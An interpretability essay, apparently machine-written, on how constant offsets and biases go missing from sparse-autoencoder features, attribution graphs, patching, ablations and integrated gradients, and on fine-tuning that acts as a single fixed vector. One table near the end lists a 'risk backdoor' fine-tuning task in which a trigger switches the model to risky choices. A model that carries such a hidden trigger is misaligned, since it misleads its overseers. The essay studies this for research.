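Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no causal mask, so no patch has the special position of a first word. Some still develop massive activations, on patches that vary from image to image. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues added learned tokens called registers to such models and suggested that registers collect information about the whole image.

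Sun, Chen and colleagues tested that idea with a mean ablation. After every layer, they replaced the state of each register with its average over 10,000 training images, so the registers could no longer carry information about the current image. They then measured the ImageNet classification accuracy of four sizes of the model.

| Model size | Normal registers | Registers fixed at their averages |
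|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

For this task, the registers work as constants. In the giant model, one of the four registers has all the massive activations and receives most of the attention from the classification token. Darcet and colleagues' interpretation could still hold for other tasks, such as outlining objects, where information about the whole image might matter more.

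### Is an explicit constant easier to inspect?

A learned slot is easier to study than a sink token because its key and value are parameters, which a researcher can read without running the model. Multiplying v′ by the head's output matrix gives what the slot adds to the residual stream when it has all the attention. A researcher can also set v′ to zero while keeping k′, which is a cleaner experiment than Shi and colleagues' test of excessive refusals because it removes the constant vector without changing that layer's attention weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues, tried learned values in small models with no chat training, so the effect of this change on refusal can't be tested in those models.

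The softmax term in gpt-oss is less informative. It has one number per head (1,536 in the smaller model and 2,304 in the larger), which shows how strong a match must be before the head becomes active. We can't learn what the model does by default from these numbers, because the term has no value vector. Any constant vector that the attention layers add must come from somewhere else, such as their value and output biases or a token that is the same in every prompt.

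It is also hard to tell whether a constant has disappeared or moved. Sun, Canziani and colleagues judged their models by perplexity, the share of sink heads and the largest activation. None of these measures would reveal a constant spread evenly over many coordinates. If a model with 4,096 coordinates added 0.5 to each of them at every token, the added vector would have a length of 32, longer than the state of an ordinary token in the middle of LLaMA2-7B. Yet no single coordinate would look unusual, and no head would need to attend to a sink. To find such a constant, researchers would have to average the residual stream over many different texts.

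## Why do explanations built from features leave constants out?

Many researchers study the residual stream with sparse autoencoders, which learn a fixed vector close to this average as a by-product. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as the sum of this fixed vector and a few active features. Researchers name the features, look for texts that activate them and diagram how they influence each other, but they usually don't name the fixed vector or include it in the diagrams.

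### The autoencoder equation

An autoencoder works on activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. It decomposes each activation x as

x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e.

The vector b is the same for every input. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and an activation f_i, which is zero or positive. The term e is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes the activations as f = σ(Wx + c), where c is a second set of fixed numbers and σ sets most activations to zero. Training minimizes the squared length of e while keeping few features active at once.

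Suppose every activation contains the same offset. The autoencoder could represent the offset with a feature that is active on every token, or include it in b. Both give the same reconstruction, but training favors b because the always-active feature would add to the number of active features on every token.

For given feature activations, the squared error is smallest when

b = (average of x) − Σ (average of f_i) d_i.

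So b is the average activation minus the features' average contribution. A forum post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, treats the b of one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 as the average residual stream entering the next layer. It then computes each head's attention score between b and itself at different distances. One head seems to attend mostly to the previous token, while the scores of the others fall off more slowly with distance. This method estimates a head's default behavior with little computation, though a frequently active feature could make the true average quite different from b.

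The training texts also affect what b contains. An autoencoder trained only on chats will tend to put whatever all chats share into b. If only a fifth of the training tokens come from chats, the same offset can instead become a feature that is active on that fifth and inactive on the rest.

A fixed difference between a model and its fine-tuned version is harder to notice. If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every activation, an autoencoder for the new model can keep all its features and change only its biases. If the decoder bias changes from b to b + d and the encoder bias from c to c − Wd, where W is the encoder's weight matrix, every feature is exactly as active as before. A researcher who compared the two models feature by feature would find no difference.

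### Which state counts as active

The toy refusal score shows another way that a default can move in or out of the fixed part. The original formula was

refusal score = 1.5 + 2 × (harm) − 3 × (known answer).

Now define "unknown answer" as 1 when "known answer" is 0, and as 0 when it is 1. The formula

refusal score = −1.5 + 2 × (harm) + 3 × (unknown answer)

gives the same score for every request. In the first version, the constant makes the model refuse a neutral request. In the second, the constant favors answering, and an active feature produces the refusal.

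Sparsity favors the version whose feature is active less often. If nine requests in ten concern something the model has information about, a "known answer" feature would be active on 90 percent of them and an "unknown answer" feature on 10 percent, so the autoencoder is more likely to learn the second. The "known answer" state then becomes part of b. The more of the autoencoder's training inputs leave a default in place, the more likely the default is to be absorbed into b and the harder it is to find as a feature.

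### Leaving out the first token

Researchers often exclude the first token when they train an autoencoder, probably because its state is so much larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's state has a norm of about 3,000, compared with about 20 for an ordinary token. A 1 percent error on the first token therefore gives a squared error of about 900, while reconstructing an ordinary token as zero gives only about 400. If the first token were included, much of the training could go toward reconstructing a state that hardly varies.

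A feature for this state would be sparse, because it would be active on only one token per text. But an autoencoder that never receives the first token is not trained to represent this state, so its features may not describe the attention sink at all. Later tokens still receive the sink's value through attention. If that value adds a nearly constant vector to their states, the vector becomes part of b.

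### Features that are active on many tokens

Some features in trained autoencoders are active on a large share of tokens, even though training favors sparse activation. Researchers disagreed about whether these dense features, also called dense latents, were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, defining dense features as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

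They set the model's activations to zero along the directions spanned by the dense features of a layer-25 autoencoder, then trained a new autoencoder on the result. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations, not just noise from training.

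Not every dense feature is necessarily a unit the model uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others together span the right directions without matching them individually. An autoencoder's settings also matter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 learned many dense features when 512 features could be active at once, and that these dense features were noticeably harder to interpret. With so many active features, an autoencoder can learn the directions along which activations vary most. This explains little about the dense features in Gemma 2 2B, because only one pair closely matches the direction of greatest variation.

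Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into classes, including these:

| What the feature tracks | Where it appears in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the text | throughout |
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | mainly before layer 10 |
| Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| The current topic of the particular text | mainly middle layers |
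| How spread out the next-token probabilities should be | last layers |
| The first letter of the next token | last layer |

The topic features change meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model toward one feature of the pair and used another language model to classify which feature the continuation fit better, based on examples of both. The result was unclear in 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. More than half of all dense features remain unexplained.

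The explained classes vary from token to token, so none is a constant offset. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features. The toy signal that took the values +1 and −1 would need such a pair, and one or the other would be active on every token even though the signal carries information.

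A study of the features that control the spread of the probabilities can easily miss a constant in the same direction. These features write along directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits through the final matrix. A larger value along them makes the state longer, so the last normalization step shrinks everything else, and the logits move closer together. Ablating one such pair made the model's predictions more confident, and holding the normalization factor fixed made this effect much smaller. But the ablation set the value along each direction to its value in b, which leaves the constant part in place, as a mean ablation does.

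Some developers have added penalties to remove dense features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue against this because many of these features have real functions. The penalties would also make it harder for a nearly constant quantity to appear as a feature, so more of it would end up in b or in the error.

### Constants in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes the method, which replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is related to an autoencoder, but it predicts the output of feed-forward layers from their input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

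Their equations have no b:

feature activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

predicted output at layer ℓ = Σ (activations at layers up to ℓ, times their output weights).

JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold, and otherwise returns zero. If the prediction doesn't include a fixed vector, the features must produce any constant part of a feed-forward layer's output, and whatever they miss becomes error.

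The graph has four kinds of node (active features, token vectors, errors and output logits) and no separate node for a bias. An error node holds the difference between a layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction at one position. It influences later nodes but has no inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues call these errors "bias-like nodes". But the researchers compute them anew for each prompt, so they are not constant offsets. A constant that the transcoder missed would be mixed in with everything else it missed on that prompt. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was about 22 percent.

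The total input to each feature equals the sum of the edges leading to it only if the graph has a node for everything that adds to the residual stream. GPT-2's attention layers add a bias that comes from no feature, token vector or error node, so a graph for GPT-2 would need an extra node to make the sums correct.

Thresholds act as hidden biases, since requiring Wx to exceed 4.5 is the same as requiring Wx − 4.5 to exceed zero. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4.5 and receives contributions of 3.0, 1.4 and 0.6 from three edges. Its activation is 5.0, and the smallest edge seems to account for 12 percent of it. Without that edge, the total falls to 4.4, below the threshold, and the feature turns off. The edges add up to the activation but leave out the threshold, so they don't show how close the feature was to turning off.

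A feature with a positive threshold and no bias cannot be active when its inputs are all zero. If it is active by default, it must be receiving input, perhaps from another feature that is nearly always active or from a chat marker. Leaving out the bias is useful here because it can force a default to appear as an edge in the graph, although the source of that edge may not be interpretable.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Refusal features were active on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such a graph can't show whether the model recognized a harmful request or refused by default because the text was unfamiliar.

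The graphs also normally show only active features, so a default that other features have suppressed does not appear. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features, which known names and questions can suppress. A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph, but must first suspect that it matters.

They also simplify the graphs for presentation, deliberately leaving out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as a feature for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. They suggest that future work might do this automatically by ignoring features that are active on every prompt in a family, which would remove constants by design. This makes sense for a study of how a model adds 36 and 59, but in a study of why a model refuses a request, it could remove the features that explain the refusal.

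### What the frozen attention hides

To keep the contributions simple, Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention, which means they record each head's attention weights on the prompt and treat them as given. The graph therefore shows what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended where it did. If a head attends to the sink, the sink's value can appear as a contribution from the first position, but the graph omits the mechanism that made the head attend there.

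In one multiple-choice example, the prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "B" because information came from the tokens of answer B, but it doesn't show how the model chose that answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap in July 2025. They returned to residual-stream autoencoders and split the state at both the attending token and the attended token into features, a bias and an error. Before the softmax, and leaving position encoding aside, a head's attention score is

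score = (features + bias + error at the query) · M · (features + bias + error at the key),

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives nine kinds of product, from pairs of features to a pair of errors. The researchers list the individual products by size.

The bias here is a fixed part of the decomposed state and includes any shift from the normalization step. A large bias term therefore does not mean that Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned bias parameters in its attention layers.

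The softmax cancels the products with the key-side bias, for the same reason that GPT-2's key bias is redundant and with the same exception for rotary position encoding. The products of the query-side bias with key features remain. Like GPT-2's query bias, they make the head attend more to certain tokens regardless of the query.

Kamath and colleagues found such a preference in the multiple-choice example. "Correct answer" features were active on the tokens of the right answer. In the heads that selected it, those features interacted both with query features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer and with the query-side bias. They conclude that these heads are always inclined to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context asks for one. In another prompt, which mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue", the query-side bias of some heads interacted with features for names,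 suggesting a standing preference for name tokens.

To see how the two contributions combine, suppose a head can attend to a sink with a score of 4, two wrong answers with scores of 0, and the right answer. The query-side bias adds 2 to the right answer's score, and a multiple-choice context adds 3.

| What contributes | Score of right answer | Attention to right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2% |
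| Bias only | 2 | 12% |
| Context only | 3 | 26% |
| Both | 5 | 72% |

The constant alone leaves most of the head's attention on the sink. The constant and the context together determine whether the head mostly attends to the right answer or mostly stays idle.

The evidence that the bias matters in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less direct than the evidence for the key features. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on answer B, added them to A or C, and measured how the model's answer changed. Changing these features alters both their product with the bias and their product with the context features, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A direct test would remove only the query-side bias, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did with GPT-2's query biases in their study of the attention sink.

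### Later work on attention heads

In May 2026 Luger, Kamath and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, re-examined the answer-selection head in *HeadVis*. None of the texts on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to match features for content the model had marked as relevant with features that are active when the model is about to produce such content.

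Luger and colleagues found that features for different kinds of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but that the head's key matrix maps them close together. A fixed query that gives one of these keys a high score will therefore give the others high scores too. So the constant, which looks like a standing preference for correct answers, may be a preference for relevant content in general, including correct answers. Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that the head has a single behavior, since they studied only a handful of examples in detail.

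Their account explains the head using pairs of query and key features, one pair of tokens at a time. They point out that this cannot show how tokens compete for attention. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B. B is often an attention sink, so a method that examines only A's score would miss that the head attends to the sink when A is absent.

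*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does take competition between tokens for attention into account. Its method removes contributions from the residual stream one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the head's attention to a token falls below a threshold. A contribution counts only if it raises one token's score relative to the others, so a constant that raises all of them equally doesn't count. For models with biases in their attention layers, the method adds an equivalent vector to the token's state before computing the score. This keeps the score exact, but makes the bias part of the token's state instead of a separate term.

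Other methods leave the constant out. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* omits a bias term from its formula for attention scores "for simplicity". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates a feature by subtracting one condition from another that differs only in that feature, which also removes whatever the two conditions share.

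Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study features through the model's weights instead of through example texts. They multiply a feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to find out how the feature changes what a token attends to and how much attention it attracts. They also multiply it by the final matrix to see which words it promotes. They do this for features, but b is a vector in the same space, so the same calculations would work on it. The result would show which words and which keys the constant favors, without any need to find texts that activate it. (No text could, since b is always present.)

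### Can a constant explain anything?

Leaving constants out is defensible because an explanation usually has to account for a difference, such as why the model answered "Austin" to one question and "Sacramento" to another. A constant contributes the same vector in both cases, so it cannot be why the answers differ. Listing it on every graph would also be tedious, like mentioning oxygen in every explanation of a house fire.

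This works well when contributions are simply added together. In the toy refusal score, a harmful request scores 2 points more than a neutral one, whatever the constant is. But the model refuses only if the total is positive, and when both signals are present, the outcome depends on the constant. An explanation that lists only the two signals would then predict the wrong behavior.

Non-linear steps make the problem worse, because the effect of a difference can depend on the constant. In the attention example, a multiple-choice context raises the attention to the right answer from 2 to 26 percent without the query-side bias, but from 12 to 72 percent with it. Even someone interested only in what the context changes would need the constant to get the size of the change right. Feature thresholds also make the effect of a difference depend on the constant.

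The defense also depends on the comparison being between two inputs. Someone who wants to know why a chat model refuses a neutral request when its base model does not is comparing two models on the same input. A constant that fine-tuning changed may explain most of that difference.

Feature methods can still reveal some defaults. Researchers found the query-side preference in Claude 3.5 Haiku through a feature-based analysis that kept the bias as a separate term. Feature methods can also reveal a default that has its own feature, even if other features usually suppress it. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This worked because the default was active on one prompt and suppressed on the other.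 The comparison would not have revealed a default that depends on a vector present in both prompts.

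## Why do methods that compare two inputs cancel constants?

Anything that two prompts share drops out of a comparison between them. In the toy refusal score, the difference between two requests is

2 × (difference in harm) − 3 × (difference in known answer),

which does not contain the 1.5. If we change the 1.5 to −1.5, every such difference stays the same, but the model now answers neutral requests and requests with both signals. Two models can therefore look identical in every comparison between inputs and still behave differently on two of the four kinds of request.

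### Patching and steering vectors

Activation patching is a widely used comparison of this type. A researcher saves an internal activation from a run on one prompt, then runs the model on a second prompt with the saved activation replacing the corresponding one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If patching one layer's output changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that layer's output contains information about the landmark.

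An activation can be written as m + d(x), where m is the part that the two prompts share. Patching replaces m + d(x) with m + d(x′), which leaves m unchanged. If a component has the same output on both prompts, patching it has exactly zero effect, however much the model depends on it. Researchers can patch to find what restores an answer or what breaks it, but in both cases they replace the constant with the same value.

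Heimersheim and Nanda present this cancellation as an advantage. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that deal with political leaders in general. The choice of prompts determines what is shared. If the second prompt is an Italian translation of the first, the meaning stays fixed and the language varies. Comparing a question with and without chat markers could reveal an offset tied to the markers. No pair of prompts can reveal a bias parameter this way, because the model adds the same bias on every prompt.

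Constants also cancel when researchers compare averages over many inputs. To build a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream to change behavior, researchers often subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. The refusal direction, for example, is the average on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) explains that the subtraction helps because activations typically share a consistent offset from zero. The average over a single set of texts includes that offset along with whatever is specific to the texts. The paper's method subtracts the offset directly, so researchers can build a steering vector without a second, contrasting set of texts.

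The resulting vector specifies a direction but not a reference point along it. Suppose activations along the refusal direction average 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones in one model, and 2 and −2 in another. The difference is 4 in both, but if each model refuses whenever the value is positive, the first typically refuses both kinds of request and the second only harmful ones. For this reason, an affine account of refusal keeps a fixed reference point as well as the direction.

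### How the replacement value affects an ablation

An ablation needs only one input, but it also compares the component's real output with a replacement. Zero ablation removes the component's constant part, while mean ablation leaves it in place.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation on the first-layer heads of a small transformer that predicts number sequences. The model's error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these heads are comparatively less useful. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that variation in their output matters little, because mean ablation keeps the constant part, which could still be essential.

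*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge as models learn to reason, used zero ablation instead of mean ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

Zeroing an attention head's output and replacing it with its average sometimes have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for grade-school word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and by 36.3 points with averages. The gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so these heads seem to matter mainly for the part of their output that varies between inputs.

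*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in small image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. One likely reason is that these units output zero on many images, so later layers often receive a zero from them but rarely receive the average.

Oskin tested whether a small set of components could reproduce a prediction alone, and the result depended heavily on what replaced the other components' outputs. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when those outputs were set to zero, 5 percent when they were set to their averages, and 3 percent when they were taken from a different input. Oskin explains that some of the other components oppose the prediction, so zeroing them can raise the predicted word's logit above its level in the intact model.

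Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that patched or ablated parts of language models, and no two used the same procedure.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average difference between the predictions of the intact model and those of the model with the component fixed at a.

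No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a randomly chosen replacement is an average of the damage from each possible constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In practice, Li and Janson look for the best constant by starting from the component's mean and improving it by gradient descent.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the name-completion prompts described earlier. For comparison, they replaced each activation with its value on a copy of the sentence that had different random names. This counterfactual ablation preserves everything the sentence template fixes, so it cancels constants as patching does.

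| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting a better constant than zero avoids almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing. Li and Janson exclude this avoidable damage as spoofing, but it is of interest in a study of constants because it measures how much the model depends on receiving a suitable constant instead of zero. The measure combines all changes in the model's predictions, so it does not show whether the constant is scaffolding or a default.

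When Li and Janson kept a circuit of only 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small and fixed the rest at optimal constants, the error was 62 percent lower than with averages and 32 percent lower than with counterfactual values. But they fit the constants to this one task, so the constants can supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit then doesn't have to compute it.

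Li and Janson also replaced the outputs of all the attention layers after a given point in GPT-2 XL with constants, at the last token only. When they did this from about layer 35 of 48, the predictions barely changed, even though the original outputs of those layers still vary at that token.

### The remainder in integrated gradients

Attribution methods divide an output among the features of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a popular one called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient for each feature:

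contribution of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The contributions that integrated gradients assigns to the input features sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness. However, the method does not attribute the baseline output f(x′) itself to any feature.

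In the toy refusal score, f(x′) for a neutral baseline equals the constant, 1.5. A request with both signals scores 0.5, so its contributions sum to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the contributions add up to approximately the whole output. They suggest a black image for object recognition and vectors of zeros for text. In the toy, setting "known answer" to 0.5 in the baseline would give a score of zero. A neutral request would then receive a contribution of −3 × (0 − 0.5) = +1.5 from "known answer". The contributions now add up to the whole score, but the default appears as the effect of a feature that the request doesn't have.

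### Two repairs from 2019

Two papers in 2019 tried to give biases a place in attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from the observation that a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so a map with one number per input can't describe it fully. Their solution treats each bias as an additional input. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, they prove that

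f(x) = Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j × ∂f/∂b_j.

For the toy request with both signals, this gives 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the constant has its own entry. In a deep network, the second sum varies with the input because a bias affects the output only through active units, so the same bias can contribute a lot on one image and nothing on another.

The other repair divides the biases among the inputs. *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) starts at the output layer and passes each layer's bias back to the nodes that feed into it, until it reaches the pixels. Together with the gradient, this recovers w and b in the linear function wx + b that matches the network near one input. This repair is the less useful one for studying defaults, because it attributes to parts of the input something the model might do without them.

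Srinivas and Fleuret's maps did better than earlier ones in tests that removed pixels from images. Others were less sure that including biases helped. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) examined the effect of biases in more than 20 image classifiers and proposed using the activations of hidden units instead.

Neither repair became standard in language-model research, probably for several reasons. Srinivas and Fleuret's maps rely on each unit in an image network responding to a small patch of the image, whereas a token's state in a transformer can depend on all the earlier text. Their formula is also exact only for ReLU networks. For other functions, they add "implicit biases" to cover whatever the gradients miss. These terms change with every input, so in a transformer, with its softmax and normalization steps, they would mix constants with other effects the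 gradients miss.

Relevance propagation, a related family of methods, has the same difficulty. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) traces the gap between its relevance scores and the model's output to biases that are "not attributable by design". *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) combines the bias and the approximation error in one term.

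Many recent language models also have no biases to attribute. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and froze the attention weights, normalization factors and gates at their values for one prompt. The output is then a sum over tokens,

output = Σ J_i x_i,

where x_i is the vector of token i and J_i is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. The sum matched the real output to about one part in a million. Nothing is left over for a bias, but the constants haven't disappeared. The beginning-of-sequence token has its own term in the sum, and its vector is the same for every prompt, so part of a default could be in that term.

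### A coordinate that always equals one

Elhage and colleagues justify leaving biases out of their analysis by noting that a bias can be written as weights on a coordinate fixed at one. This works for a whole transformer if every token vector includes that coordinate, no layer changes it, and each layer stores its bias in the weights that multiply it. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University teach the same trick. Elhage and colleagues add that in attention-only models, biases mostly amount to fixed additions to the logits.

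This algebra assumes a model without normalization, a simplification Elhage and colleagues also make. With RMSNorm, a layer would receive 1/r instead of 1, where r is the root mean square of the token's state. The effective bias would be b/r, which shrinks as the state grows. A massive activation avoids this problem because it accounts for nearly all of r.

The argument does not show which behavior the coordinate supports. Every layer uses the same 1, so setting it to zero would remove all the model's biases at once and probably ruin its output. The weights on the coordinate might keep the output grammatical in one layer and make refusals more likely in another. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to remove the weights one layer at a time and check which outputs change.

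Methods that compare two inputs still can't detect a bias after it is folded into the weights, which adds an input coordinate fixed at 1. Patching that coordinate has no effect because it is 1 on both prompts. Integrated gradients multiplies each coordinate's average gradient by the input value minus the baseline value, so it assigns this coordinate zero if the baseline is also 1 there. A baseline of 0 at that coordinate would give the constant its own contribution.

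### Prompts without content

A more direct way to find a default is to give the model an input with nothing to respond to, like the neutral request in the toy. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020. They showed it two labeled film reviews, one negative and one positive, then asked it to label the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent, a logit lead of 0.48.

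To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues divide each answer's probability by its probability on content-free inputs, which subtracts a constant from its logarithm. If "N/A" were the only such input, a review would count as positive only when the model gave "positive" a probability above 61.8 percent, instead of 50 percent. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across a range of tasks.

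Part of this default comes from the prompt. When most of the example reviews were positive but the last one was negative, a smaller version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. The constant is therefore the same for every review given with those examples, but it can differ with other examples. Another part comes from word frequency. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally favored topics with more common names.

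The result also depends on which input counts as empty, which is the baseline problem again. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) compared six candidates, including the beginning-of-sequence token alone, and none was best on every task. Using "Answer:" instead of that token improved scores on math problems but made ordinary text less similar to human writing. Even a well-chosen empty input shows only the combined effect of a model's constants, not where they are in the model.

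*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current chat and reasoning models can still lean heavily toward "yes" or "no". It therefore measures each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", and uses the lower of the two as the model's score. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0, whereas averaging the two accuracies would give it 50 percent.

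Models also show defaults in open-ended text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." without chat markers, and collected 256,000 continuations. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models wrote fiction and other literary text most often, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. These preferences did not reliably indicate ability, since gpt-oss almost never wrote about law but was not necessarily worse at legal tasks.

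When Kwon and Zou put the usual chat markers around the same openings, the models instead often generated questions about what the user wanted. The markers changed the default output without adding a topic or request.

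## Can fine-tuning install a behavior by adding one fixed vector?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original on the same text can reveal a constant offset that would cancel if we compared one model's internal states on two texts. Let d(x) be the fine-tuned model's internal state at some layer on a text x, minus the original model's. If d(x) is the same for every text, fine-tuning has only added a constant offset at that layer. Experiments since 2025 suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow topic often comes close to this, even when the resulting behavior looks complicated.

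### How a change in the weights can act as a constant

Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. In the simplest version, which has rank 1, the adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. If the layer's input is z, the adapter changes its output by

(a · z) b.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the update from a rank-one adapter as a fixed direction with an input-dependent weight. A rank-64 adapter adds the sum of 64 such terms.

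The change is nearly constant if the weight a · z is steady. If μ is the average input, then

a · z = a · μ + a · (z − μ),

and the first term is the same for every input. A weight that stays between 9.5 and 10.5 gives almost a fixed vector. A weight that ranges from −10 to 10 does not, although the direction is always b. Even a model without bias parameters can acquire a new constant in this way.

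### Learning something the training data never state

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how a model uses information that is only implicit in its fine-tuning data to answer a different kind of question. This type of generalization seems to require much more than adding a constant vector. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier research.

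| Task | Fine-tuning data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices that are always risky, or always safe, without labels saying so | Does the model identify its own attitude to risk? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities | Can it name the city and answer questions about it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | Can it describe the function in words and code? |
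| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Does it report having a trigger? |

They trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward layers, either throughout the model or in a single layer. On the first three tasks, one adapter in the best layer did at least as well as adapters in every layer. The best layer was layer 22 for risk, layer 15 for the city of Tokyo and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2.

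Wang, Engels and colleagues recorded the single adapter's contribution at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The absolute cosine similarity between contributions was close to 1 for almost all 780 pairs of tokens. A rank-1 adapter would produce this result automatically, but this adapter had rank 64, so its contributions could have pointed in many directions.

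This test shows that the contributions lie along one line, but not that they are constant, because absolute cosine similarity ignores both sign and length. For better evidence, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector, added to the original model, that had the average direction and size of the adapter's contributions. On the function task, the model could also identify the function with this vector, though less reliably than with the adapter. Some of the adapter's effect therefore seems to depend on how its contribution varies.

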